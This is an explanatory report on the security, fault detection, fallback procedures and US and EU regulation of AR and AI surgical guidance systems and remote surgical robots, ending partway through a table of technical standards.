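A single malicious message could trigger the emergency stop on a remote surgical robot, and repeated messages could keep the robot from restarting. This may leave its instruments inside the patient, whereas a surgeon whose overlay is switched off still has an ordinary view of the patient. Someone at the bedside must therefore be able to take control of the robot without using the network.

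Remote surgery is also moving onto more exposed networks. Jin and colleagues point out that surgeons in New York removed a patient's gallbladder in Strasbourg over a leased private line in 2001, whereas recent projects use commercial 5G and fiber networks.

### Where the research is thin

*Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026) reviews 65 papers on XR security and privacy published from 2017 to 2024 and sorts them into four layers: device, user, network and cloud. Of the 43 studies in its table of attacks, 27 cover attacks on the device and only two cover attacks on the cloud. About 20% of the papers propose countermeasures, and few of those protect the network or the cloud. This gap matters for surgery because planning may depend on a cloud service and remote guidance always depends on a network.

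Most of the device attacks also steal information, for example by using a wearer's head movements to work out what they are typing. Such attacks could expose a surgeon's password, but they don't move an overlay.

Anjum and Mahmud's review covers attacks in health care and others that could apply there. They found that most researchers use generic or artificial test setups, without user studies or deployment in clinical use. This literature therefore doesn't provide a rate of successful attacks on surgery.

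The review also proposes a risk score from 1 to 10 that combines six factors, with patient safety weighted at 30%. The weights are the researchers' own starting point. An attack that was certain to be fatal but scored as low as possible on everything else would get

0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 3.00 + 0.20 + 0 = 3.6

which the scale classes as "moderate". A hospital could use the score to sort a long list of threats, but it should consider any attack that could kill a patient separately.

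### What each protection stops and misses

**Authentication** requires people and devices to prove their identity. It stops people without a valid account, and it would have stopped the Raven II from accepting commands from unknown senders. It doesn't stop an insider, someone with a stolen password, or software that misbehaves while the right surgeon is logged in. It also has to work for someone wearing sterile gloves. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (Cayir, Acar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the HoloLens 2 can recognize its wearer's iris, but that the Pico Neo 3 Pro requires a login only for its app store. A hospital therefore can't assume that a headset will block unauthorized users.

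**Digital signatures** reveal changes to scans and plans. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the scan and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if someone has changed a single voxel, the check fails. Each later file should also include the fingerprints of the files it came from. For a plan, the signature would be

*s* = Sign(*H*(plan, patient, time, software version, *H*(scan), *H*(anatomical model)))

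where *H* computes a fingerprint. The system should check the whole chain again in the operating room, because someone could alter or replace a file after the surgeon approves it. Including the patient and the time helps the system reject another patient's plan or an outdated one, even though both have valid signatures.

It matters where a scan is signed. In the hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues, the scans were altered between the scanner and the archive, so a signature added by the archive would have marked the fakes as authentic. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but the researchers had never seen an archive use them.

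A valid signature shows that a plan hasn't changed since it was signed, but the plan can still be wrong, for example because a segmentation model missed an artery. In the incision-point demonstration, the surgeon would have signed the shifted points. To catch that attack, the surgeon could compare the stored plan with the original scan on a second computer that doesn't run the planning software.

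**Signed software** lets a device refuse programs that its manufacturer hasn't approved. It could have blocked the altered planning software, unless the attacker had compromised the manufacturer and obtained a valid signature. It doesn't remove flaws from approved programs, and it works only if hospitals keep it switched on. Cayir and colleagues describe malware that records the screen of a headset in developer mode after the wearer connects it to an infected computer. They also cite researchers who tested sample ransomware on a Quest 2 and concluded that the headset was vulnerable to such attacks.

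Separate networks make it harder for malware on an office computer to reach the operating room. They don't stop a person with physical access, an infected maintenance laptop or an attack through a permitted cloud connection. Mirsky and colleagues designed their scan-altering software to work without an internet connection, so an archive isn't necessarily safe because it is isolated.

Encrypted links keep outsiders from reading scans, video and commands. Protocols that also authenticate each message let the recipient detect any alteration. Neither measure stops an attacker from blocking or delaying messages. Bonaci and colleagues suggest that staff at both ends of a remote operation exchange a secret by phone to confirm that they have connected to each other.

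In 2015, the team found that encrypting data between the robot and the console used about 3 MB of memory and no noticeable extra processor time. They feared that encrypting and authenticating all the video would be too slow, but this is less of a worry now. A processor that encrypts 2 GB per second needs about 3 milliseconds to encrypt an uncompressed high-definition frame of about 6.2 MB, and decrypting it at the other end takes a similar time. The total of about 6 milliseconds would use 12% of a 50-millisecond latency allowance. Compressed video is far smaller, so the delay would usually be negligible. Older headsets may be slower, and manufacturers should measure latency with encryption switched on.

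**A software parts list** gives the name and version of every outside component in a product. US law already requires one for many connected medical devices. When someone discovers a flaw in a game engine or video library, the hospital can quickly see which of its systems contain that component. The list doesn't reveal unknown flaws or fix any.

**Fast patching** shortens the time in which attackers can use a known flaw. If fixes appear at random times and a hospital installs them every 90 days, flaws stay open for an average of 45 days after a fix is available. Installing them weekly reduces this to three or four days. But a patch can break something. FDA blamed a software design change for one of the TruDi recalls. Manufacturers therefore have to repeat the relevant accuracy tests before they release a security fix, which is easier if the tests are automated.

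*A defensive model and implementation baseline for the metaverse* (Qamar et al., 2025) catalogs general XR defenses, some of which have little use in surgery. Personal boundaries against virtual harassment, for example, don't protect a surgical plan from tampering. The catalog also covers forensics and incident reporting, which hospitals need more. Without a record of who changed which file, an investigator can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault.

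### Requirements for security

The deadlines and test periods below are judgments, since no published data show what is fast enough. A hospital may need stricter ones for remote surgery.

1. **Integrity.** The scanner signs each scan, and every later file carries a signature that covers its sources, the patient, the time and the software version. The system checks the whole chain in the operating room before it shows any guidance. Testers change one voxel, one plan coordinate, the patient's identity and one program file, and substitute an outdated plan. The system rejects the result in all 20 trials of each change. The surgeon approves the stored plan on a second computer that doesn't run the planning software.
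2. **Access.** Every person and device has its own identity, and the system accepts video and commands only from authenticated sources. Suppliers can connect for maintenance only when the hospital opens the connection, and never during an operation. Independent testers spend ten working days with a connection to the hospital network and an ordinary staff account. They cannot alter a plan, a video frame or a command without the system rejecting the change and recording it.
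3. **Deliberately altered images.** Testers who know the model's internal parameters try to make it miss or misplace each critical structure, including with changes that resemble lighting. The manufacturer reports the success rate of each attack. If any attack pushes errors beyond the model's limit, the manufacturer doesn't count the model as a safeguard against tampering, and relies on authenticated images instead.
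4. **Availability.** Before the patient receives an anesthetic, the operating room has a local copy of everything the guidance needs. Testers disconnect the internet, the hospital network and each supplier's service in turn during every step. The guidance continues, or the system removes it with a warning within half a second. In remote surgery, staff at the bedside can take control and withdraw the instruments even while an attacker floods the network or repeatedly triggers the emergency stop.
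5. **Patching.** The manufacturer supplies a current parts list with every software version. Within three days of the publication of a serious flaw in a listed part, it tells hospitals whether the flaw affects the system. Within 14 days, it provides a tested fix or a temporary safeguard for any flaw that could let an attacker change or stop the guidance. The hospital installs it within seven days. Once a headset or operating system no longer receives security updates, the hospital stops using it for guidance.

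## Detecting faults and returning to conventional surgery

Even a plan that nobody has tampered with may stop matching the patient during the operation, for example if the patient's head slips in its clamp. A dependable system therefore has to keep checking its guidance throughout, and the team needs a practiced way to continue without it.

Navigation in brain surgery can lose accuracy without anyone noticing. *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy* (Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues, 2013) reports repeated checks of conventional navigation at set points during operations on 55 patients. The average error was 2.9 mm after registration. Attaching the surgical drapes added 2.7 mm, and attaching the retractors that hold the skin open added 1.2 mm. The overall added error was 1.3 mm after 30 minutes and 4.4 mm after five and a half hours. The operations took place in 2011, but drapes and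 retractors still pull on patients and markers.

### What a system can check while it runs

The simplest check is to touch a known landmark with a tracked probe. This can reveal a marker that has moved on the bone, a bent probe or a headset that has lost its position. However, it tests only one point, and a fault that starts after one touch can't be found until the next. If the team checks every 30 minutes, a fault that starts at a random moment goes undetected for 15 minutes on average.

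The errors a surgeon can detect also depend on the landmark. A surgeon can drill small holes in the skull around the opening, record their positions and touch them again later to check for a shift. But *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* notes that this can't correct a shift that happened before the holes were recorded, because the recorded positions already include it. Blood vessels on the brain's surface appear in the original scan, so they can reveal an earlier shift, as well as movement of the brain itself. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* describes using these vessels to check and correct the overlay, and using ultrasound to verify the navigation before the surgeon removes tissue.

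Touching a landmark interrupts the surgeon, but software can run other checks continuously. For example, it can compare the headset's tracking with a second source, such as a camera in the room. Zachmann and colleagues, in a paper from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, explain that an outside source is useful because headsets rely heavily on proprietary tracking algorithms. Researchers can therefore hardly measure the tracking error, and the surgeon doesn't know how accurate the tracking is at any moment. They describe external cameras as an interim solution and want future headsets to show their accuracy and any error state in real time.

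A room camera can catch drift in the headset, but not a fault that affects both. If both track the same marker and someone knocks it, they will give the same wrong position. A second marker in the same bone makes this fault detectable. The software can calculate one marker's position relative to the other, just as the TESSA prototype located its probe relative to the bone. The result should stay constant however the patient or the camera moves. If it changes by more than the normal measurement noise, at least one marker has moved. With two markers, the software can't tell which one, but with three it can usually rely on the pair whose relative position hasn't changed.

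Two stable markers on one bone can't show that a neighboring bone has moved. *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement* cites reports of screws misplaced by about 3 to 6 mm because vertebrae had moved relative to each other after registration. In the neck, the pedicles that hold these screws are only 4 to 5.5 mm wide. A new scan would reveal the movement, but each scan adds radiation exposure. The operations in *Minimally Invasive, CT Neuronavigated Posterolateral Pedicle Screw Placement in Upper Cervical Spine* already used a median of three scans each.

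Software can also look for measurements that contradict each other. If the surgeon rests a probe on the surface of a bone and the display shows the tip 4 mm inside it, the segmentation, registration, tracking or calibration is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If the model has slid along a smooth stretch of bone, the tip still appears on the surface, so this check misses the error.

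Stale data are easier to detect. Every tracked position should carry the time at which the camera captured it, so the display software can calculate its age. This exposes a frozen camera or a congested connection. If the software instead adds the time when the data arrive, an old position looks new. Even a correct capture time can't expose a fresh measurement that is wrong. Warnings can also be late. *Computed tomography and structured light imaging guided orthopedic navigation puncture system* notes that current systems use software or sensors to warn of a shifted reference marker, but that navigation may lag because the images refresh at a limited rate.

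A watchdog timer detects when the guidance program stops running. The program must reset the timer at short intervals, and if the resets stop, the timer switches the display to the plain view. The timer needs its own hardware, or it may freeze along with the program. A faulty program can keep resetting the timer while redrawing an old position, so each reset should require a newly captured measurement.

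These checks all test whether the guidance is current and aligned, so they would not reliably detect an artery that the AI model left out. The model's confidence is also a poor indicator of such omissions.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one in 500 checks involves a real fault, and a monitor catches 95% of faults but raises a false alarm on 2% of fault-free checks. In 10,000 checks, the monitor will catch 19 of the 20 faults and raise about 200 false alarms. Only 19 of the roughly 219 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

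A surgeon who gets ten false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them. If the surgeon responds to only half of the alarms, a monitor that catches 95% of faults on the test bench protects against fewer than half of them in surgery. A less sensitive monitor could protect against more faults if the surgeon trusted its alarms.

| Monitor, in 10,000 checks with 20 faults | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
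|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Two independent checks, alarm if either finds a fault | 20 | 395 | 5% |
| Two independent checks, alarm only if both find a fault | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| The same, but the second check repeats half of the false alarms | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| One check that catches 80% and wrongly alarms on 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

Requiring two independent checks to agree removes almost all the false alarms but adds one missed fault. The software could raise a quiet warning and the surgeon could then touch a landmark, so a false alarm would take only a few seconds.

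Most of the benefit disappears if the same conditions disrupt both checks. Zachmann and colleagues list intense surgical lights and reflective, featureless surfaces among the severe challenges for tracking, and these could disrupt the headset's cameras and the room camera at once. A check that touches bone with a probe is less likely to fail for the same reasons, although the probe still needs tracking.

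Alarms are also more likely to be real at moments when faults are more likely. If a fault is present at one in 20 checks just after staff attach the drapes, 71% of the single monitor's alarms at that point are real.

Even a low false-alarm rate per check can produce frequent alarms when the software checks constantly. A monitor that checked every frame of a 60-frame-per-second video and wrongly alarmed on 2% of them would raise more than one false alarm per second. Manufacturers should therefore report false alarms per hour of guidance. The software can filter out brief glitches by waiting until a fault persists for several frames, but this delays the warning.

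### Warn, freeze, remove, switch or stop

| Response | What happens | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The overlay stays, with a visible warning | Accuracy is in doubt and nothing critical is close | The surgeon keeps following the overlay |
| Freeze | The last image stays, marked as old | The image is beside the operating field, for reference | An image frozen over the patient looks current |
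| Remove | The overlay disappears, and a message gives the reason | The alignment is wrong or unknown | The surgeon loses help in the middle of a step |
| Switch | The team continues with standard navigation | The display has failed but the registration is sound | A shared registration carries the error over |
| Stop | The surgeon makes the patient safe, then pauses or changes the operation | No remaining guidance is good enough | Bleeding may not allow a pause |

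A blank display can be safer than a wrong one because the surgeon returns to conventional surgery, which has known results. A wrong overlay can be off by any amount, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some surgeons would follow it.

Removing the overlay at every alarm isn't automatically right, though. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *w* the extra risk from following a wrong overlay, and *b* the extra risk from continuing without one, both compared with correct guidance. Removal is safer when

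*p* × *w* > *b*

With the single monitor, *p* is 9%, so a wrong overlay would have to be about 12 times as dangerous as no overlay to justify removing it, which may well be the case next to the carotid artery. When two independent checks agree, *p* is 82%, and a wrong overlay need only be 1.2 times as dangerous. If the tracking data have stopped arriving, the overlay is out of date, and the system should remove it without waiting for a second check.

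Losing the overlay is a much bigger problem if the surgeon's view disappears with it. In July 2026, FDA authorized SportSuite Vision, which shows arthroscopic video in a headset during hip surgery. Stryker (2026), the manufacturer, announced the first operation with it on September 1, using an Apple Vision Pro. If the headset goes dark, the surgeon can't see the instruments inside the joint. FDA's order requires the labeling to tell users to have a traditional monitor available as a backup. This is sensible, but the order sets no time limit for removing the headset and resuming on the monitor. The order for TESSA lists no backup display, presumably because its overlay already appears on ordinary arthroscopic video.

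### Delays and broken links in remote surgery

If the link breaks during remote surgery, the surgeon loses both the picture and control of the instruments. The robot can hold its instruments still to prevent stray movements, but it can't stop a new bleed that way, so someone at the bedside has to take over.

Measurements are available from recent remote operations on patients. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of prostate and kidney operations in China, 32 remote and 31 local, between December 2023 and April 2024. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes six liver operations, also in China. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports operations on five patients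 between two hospitals in São Paulo. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (2025) covers a much longer link, between Asia and the Middle East.

| Operations | Distance | Round-trip network delay | Interruptions | Local backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023–2024 | 1,000 to 2,800 km | Means of 20.1 to 47.5 ms | No switch to local control | Second console |
| Liao and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 1,200 km | 16 to 130 ms | One, of about 3 minutes | Second console |
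| *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* | 28,000 km round trip | Mean of 164 ms, maximum of 197 ms | None | Local surgeon |
| Artifon and colleagues, February–March 2026 | 5 km | About 12 ms | One, and the bedside surgeon finished | Bedside surgeon |

Most of the longest delay, 164 ms, is due to distance. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a 28,000 km round trip takes at least 140 ms. Better equipment could remove only about 24 ms. These figures exclude some delays the surgeon experiences, such as encoding and decoding the video, which took another 18 to 30 ms in the liver operations.

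The delays were steady enough for surgeons to complete the operations, but cable problems recurred. In São Paulo, a cable at the patient's hospital came loose near the end of a prostate operation, although the network kept working. The bedside surgeon took over for about the last ten minutes, without complications. A disconnected network cable also caused the interruption in the liver series. The only failure in the Chinese trial occurred in the local surgery group, where equipment had crushed a cable before the patient received an anesthetic. The trial's remote operations had a backup communication line, but such a line would not have helped in São Paulo.

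These studies are too small to establish how often links fail. Even with no failures in 32 remote operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* reports two successful operations with delays of at most 12 ms. Both took place between the same two São Paulo hospitals and are probably the two chest operations that Artifon and colleagues already counted.

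The São Paulo team had decided beforehand to hand over if the delay or picture quality became unacceptable, if video or control was lost, or if there was a medical need for someone at the bedside. They rehearsed the handover, and every operation had a bedside surgeon who could finish it alone. When a power cut hit the patient's hospital during another operation, a battery-backed supply kept the robot running.

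Their plan set no numerical limit on delay and left the decision to the remote surgeon. That works when the link fails suddenly, but a surgeon may adapt to a slowly growing delay and not notice how long it has become. The team also recorded the delay only once per operation, at the end, so any earlier rise would have been missed.

An interruption is more serious at some points in an operation than at others. Liao and colleagues routinely clamped the liver's blood supply for part of the operation. Losing control for three minutes during that time would leave the liver without blood for longer, unless someone at the table could release the clamp. The bedside team therefore needs to know at every stage what the remote surgeon is holding, clamping or about to cut.

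### Cloud services and consumer headsets

ReachMD, a medical education site, describes a workflow in which TESSA needs Amazon's servers only before the operation, to build the bone model. A server failure a week before surgery would delay the plan, but a hospital with a local copy shouldn't be affected by a failure during surgery. A design that sent live video to the cloud and waited for each outline would be far more fragile, because every network fault would affect the overlay.

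A supplier can also shut down a cloud service permanently, which would leave hospitals with working equipment but no way to prepare new patients. Headsets carry a similar risk. Zachmann and colleagues note that medical device companies typically work in cycles of around ten years and must support their products throughout, whereas headset makers release new models every year and often abandon old ones within a few years. They also call consumer headsets in surgical navigation an "unquantified clinical risk" because the manufacturers didn't design, test or certify them for medical use.

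More than half of the 61 clinical studies that Nicolai and colleagues reviewed used HoloLens headsets, which Microsoft no longer makes. Eleven used the original HoloLens and 23 used the HoloLens 2. (The review puts the combined share at more than 65%, but 34 out of 61 is 56%.) *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027* (Foley, 2024) reported that production had ended by October 1, 2024, while *HoloLens 2's Exit Exposes a Hardware Problem for Medical AR* (Williams, 2026) gives December 2024. Microsoft offered its partners the remaining stock first-come, first-served, according to Road to VR's *Microsoft Discontinues HoloLens 2, Support to End in 2027*.

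Support for the original HoloLens ended on December 10, 2024. The HoloLens 2 will receive fixes until December 31, 2027. A Microsoft employee, replying to Chengm (2025), *Microsoft stops HoloLens 2 production, support to end in 2027*, quoted the company's commitment to fix critical security issues and software regressions that affect major functionality. A small tracking error that matters only to surgeons might not qualify. A hospital that bought a HoloLens 2 in September 2024 will get little more than three years of support. Williams found in August 2026 that several medical products still publicly referred to the device.

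Moving to another consumer headset doesn't solve the problem. Meta's Quest 2, which Qayyum and colleagues used for their altered planning scene, will get its last operating system release between January and March 2027 and security patches only until the end of that year (Luna, 2026, *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year*). The outlook for Apple's headset is uncertain. Charlton (2026), in *Apple's Vision Pro Layoffs Were Broader Than First Reported*, cites a Bloomberg report that the layoffs included people working on device security, testing and the headset's operating system. Velasco (2026), in *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes*, describes failed attempts to revive the product line. Neither article shows that Apple will stop supporting the current model, but a hospital that buys SportSuite Vision for ten years of use has good reason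 to ask whether it will.

Zachmann and colleagues recommend open standards such as OpenXR, which lets the same software run on headsets from different makers, and open-source graphics engines, whose owners can't suddenly change the license terms. This would reduce the cost of rewriting software, but the software would still need to be tested again. The FDA's order for SportSuite Vision requires separate tests with every compatible headset, covering color, latency, distortion, contrast, spatial accuracy, response to room light and video quality.

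The FDA order for TESSA requires the labeling to state a shelf life or service period, but the order for SportSuite Vision doesn't, even though only SportSuite Vision depends on a consumer headset.

### Requirements for detection and fallback

Nobody has established how quickly a surgical team needs to recover from each fault, so the time limits below are starting points that a manufacturer can tighten for a particular procedure.

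1. **Detection time.** Testers freeze the video, stop the tracking, delay the data and crash the guidance program, with at least 59 trials of each. In every trial, the system marks the overlay as out of date as soon as the data exceed the procedure's latency limit, and removes it within half a second of the fault. Testers also shift the patient's marker by the largest movement that the error budget allows, and the system warns within two seconds in all 59 trials. In simulated operations with blood, smoke and bright surgical lights, false alarms average no more than one in ten hours of guidance. Thirty hours without a false alarm would show this with 95% confidence.
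2. **Fallback behavior.** For each fault and each step of the operation, the manufacturer specifies whether the system warns, freezes, removes the overlay, switches to standard navigation or tells the team to stop. It never leaves a frozen overlay on the patient. After any loss of alignment, the overlay returns only when the surgeon has confirmed a landmark that the registration didn't use. Backup navigation doesn't rely on the part that failed. If the surgeon sees the operating field only through a headset, a conventional monitor shows the same live video throughout, and at least 15 intended users each resume work on it within ten seconds of a sudden blackout.
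3. **Rehearsal.** Before its first patient and every six months afterwards, each team practices an unannounced loss of guidance during the most dangerous step and completes the procedure conventionally. In remote surgery, a surgeon who can finish the operation alone stays at the bedside. The handover plan includes a numerical limit on delay, and the system records the delay continuously. In rehearsals that include a disconnected local cable, the bedside surgeon has control within 60 seconds.
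4. **Length of support.** At the time of sale, the manufacturer gives an end date for the support of every part that the guidance needs, including the headset, its operating system and any cloud service. Each part has at least five years of committed security updates left, or the manufacturer has already repeated the accuracy and latency tests with a replacement. Hospitals receive at least two years' notice before any part loses support.

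## What regulators require and what the evidence can show

FDA's order for SportSuite Vision sets no time limit for returning to an ordinary monitor. Such a limit is one of many requirements that a careful hospital would want but that don't bind manufacturers. Regulators recommend some of these requirements, are still drafting others, and haven't addressed the rest.

### What 510(k) clearance establishes

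FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a manufacturer has to prove. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, by FDA official Agler (2026), summarizes the main routes. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices need 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show only substantial equivalence to an existing device, called the predicate. When a device takes the de novo route, as TESSA did, FDA writes special controls, which are binding requirements for that type of device. The new device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

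FDA's list of augmented and virtual reality devices has 109 entries, 107 of which have 510(k) numbers. The other two, headset treatments for pain and for lazy eye, came through the de novo route, and none of the 109 has premarket approval.

A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if the two have the same intended use and the same technology. If the technology differs, the new device can still qualify if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA can ask for bench, animal or clinical data. But the standard is relative, so if nobody knows how often the predicate makes a dangerous error, showing equivalence doesn't reveal the new device's error rate either. FDA normally reviews the manufacturer's test reports rather than testing the device itself.

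Special controls are more specific. A competitor that claims equivalence to TESSA must meet the controls in TESSA's order. That order doesn't mention AI, so it sets no particular test for a segmentation model, although FDA's reviewers can still ask about one.

Some software that advises doctors falls outside the FDA's authority. Agler lists four conditions for this exemption, and the first is that the software doesn't acquire or process medical images. A program that segments a scan therefore counts as a device, even if a surgeon reviews everything it produces.

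Adding autonomy can move a device into a higher class. Agler gives two examples of products that use machine learning to track instruments in surgical video. Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera to keep an instrument in the center of the picture. Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide marks where on the screen an instrument left the view. If the model mistakes one instrument for another, Touch Surgery Aide puts a mark in the wrong place, but Maestro moves the surgeon's view. Agler warns that an autonomous system may act on an error before anyone can stop it.

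### What one spine headset's tests showed

Augmedics obtained its first clearance for xvision in December 2019 and its sixth in October 2025. One example of the published evidence for such a system is a cadaver test that Camilo Molina and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Neurosurgery: Spine* in 2021.

Surgeons wearing the headset placed 93 screws and 20 needles through the skin of five cadaver torsos. Two neuroradiologists graded the positions on CT scans and rated 112 of the 113 acceptable. The other had broken through the wall of a pedicle in the upper back by more than 2 mm. On average, the screw tips were 1.98 mm from the planned position, and the screws were 1.29 degrees off the planned angle. Both averages were clearly below the regulatory limits of 3 mm and 3 degrees that Molina and colleagues used for comparison.

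This is a good result, but the limits apply to averages. If the errors follow the same bell curve in all three directions, a mean of 1.98 mm implies that about 12% of screws are more than 3 mm off. One bad placement in 113 is compatible with a true rate of bad placements of about 4%. That figure is optimistic because it treats every screw as independent, and screws in the same torso can share a registration error. Cadavers don't breathe or bleed, so the test couldn't measure how well the system works when a patient does.

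### The cybersecurity rules with legal force

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give FDA a list of the software's components and a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. It must provide regular updates for ordinary known flaws and a fix "as soon as possible" for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, but the law sets no deadline in days.

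FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), goes further than the law, with recommendations on design, labeling and the documents that manufacturers should submit. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, explains that the law requires the parts list, while the guidance recommends a machine-readable format for it and a threat model that covers every point where data cross from one trusted area to another. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), FDA classed the February 2026 version as an update for minor changes or technical clarifications and aligned it with the agency's new quality management rules.

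In practice, the difference between FDA's legal requirements and its advice is smaller than it appears. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) calls the recommendations non-binding but tells companies to check that they meet FDA's expectations. Blue Goat Cyber reports that FDA can put a submission on hold at the first technical screening if legally required information is missing, and that reviewers usually raise other gaps later. A manufacturer may use a different method from the one in the guidance but should expect to have to justify it.

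Section 524B applies only to submissions made on or after March 29, 2023, and FDA had already decided 52 of the 109 entries on its augmented and virtual reality list by then. Manufacturers have since submitted newer versions of some of those products, but the law doesn't cover the older versions until their manufacturers make a new submission. It also binds manufacturers, not hospitals, so it would not have required the hospital in the covert test by Mirsky and colleagues to encrypt its scans.

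### Model changes agreed in advance

A new version of an AI model may need a new clearance, which discourages manufacturers from fixing a model that does badly on some patients. A white paper on AI regulation from the surgical society SAGES argues that the current device classes were designed for products whose functions stay fixed.

Since 2022, US law has let FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and how they could affect safety. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. FDA already includes such plans in definitions of device types. For example, *CDRH New* (2026) lists a June classification for radiology software "With Predetermined Change Control Plan".

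For a surgical system, a plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the segmentation model on scans from a new make of scanner. The plan relies on tests to catch bad models, and a test becomes less reliable each time the developer reuses it. Suppose a model with too many errors has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions on independent sets of patients, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer reuses the same patients, the tests are no longer independent, but the probability may be even higher because the developer can tune the model to those patients.

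### What FDA is still drafting

On September 24, 2026, FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots. The 50-page draft covers system stability, latency, control of instruments, visualization, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Several of these topics matter just as much for an overlay. But the draft is about robots, so it probably won't apply to a system such as TESSA, which never moves an instrument.

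In a November 23 comment letter listed by Targeted News Service, the device makers' association AdvaMed urges FDA to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and align the draft with its other guidance. Alignment is a reasonable request, because two documents with different security expectations would create work without making anyone safer. Weaker requirements are harder to justify for robots that surgeons control over a network, given how easily Bonaci and colleagues took over a research robot.

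FDA followed the draft with a workshop on December 2 and 3 about robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely. The workshop, which imposed no requirements, was meant to help the agency learn more about users' experience and to exchange ideas about benefits and risks, according to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has authorized more than 50 robotic systems.

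In January 2025, FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices in general, covering what to submit and how to manage a model throughout its life, but has not yet finalized it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA wants to finalize both drafts in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027; the final versions will still be advisory.

The most speculative document is a discussion paper on generative AI, which FDA published on August 18, 2026. Most segmentation models aren't generative, but a program that watches an operation and answers the surgeon's questions could be. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An overlay that labels an artery would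 therefore rank as less risky than one that shows the surgeon where to cut, and both would rank as riskier near the brain than in the knee.

The paper also proposes testing such software somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical use. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs during real care but nobody acts on its output. Under another proposal, a company that licenses its AI model to device makers could give FDA confidential information about the model, which the device makers could then refer to in their own submissions.

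FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes sense when early mistakes are easy to correct. In surgery, monitoring may reveal a fault only after it has permanently injured someone, so the case for this exchange is much weaker. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change FDA policy.

### Europe's two laws

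The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an independent organization called a notified body to assess all but the lowest-risk devices before they go on sale. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or make surgery necessary, and to class III, the highest class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. On a plain reading, planning software that could lead an instrument into the carotid artery belongs in class III, although the exact intended use matters. TruDi needed only 510(k) clearance in the United States.

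The regulation also requires manufacturers to protect their software against unauthorized access, to evaluate clinical evidence, and to keep collecting data after the sale. They must report a death within 10 days of learning of it and most other serious incidents within 15. The usual US deadline for manufacturers is 30 days.

The AI Act adds requirements for the AI itself. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess the device. This covers most AI used to guide surgery. The notified body checks the AI requirements when it assesses the device, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second certificate. One set of technical documents can serve both laws.

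The Act sets specific requirements for several problems that device law covers only in general terms. Training and test data must represent the system's intended patients. The system must record events automatically, and its design must help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against attacks that include adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The Act sets no numerical limits, so a manufacturer still has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Like US law, it allows for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

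None of these high-risk requirements applies to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028, at the latest. A month later, it also proposed that most of the high-risk requirements apply to medical devices only through later device rules. For now, a manufacturer selling surgical AI in Europe has to satisfy the device regulation. One that plans a launch in 2027 or later should check the amended text of the Act.

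### Four technical standards

Manufacturers use technical standards to show regulators that they have followed accepted practice. The four most relevant standards mostly describe how to do the work without setting the important limits.

| Standard | What it covers | What the manufacturer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Finding hazards, estimating and reducing risks, and judging what remains | How much risk is acceptable |
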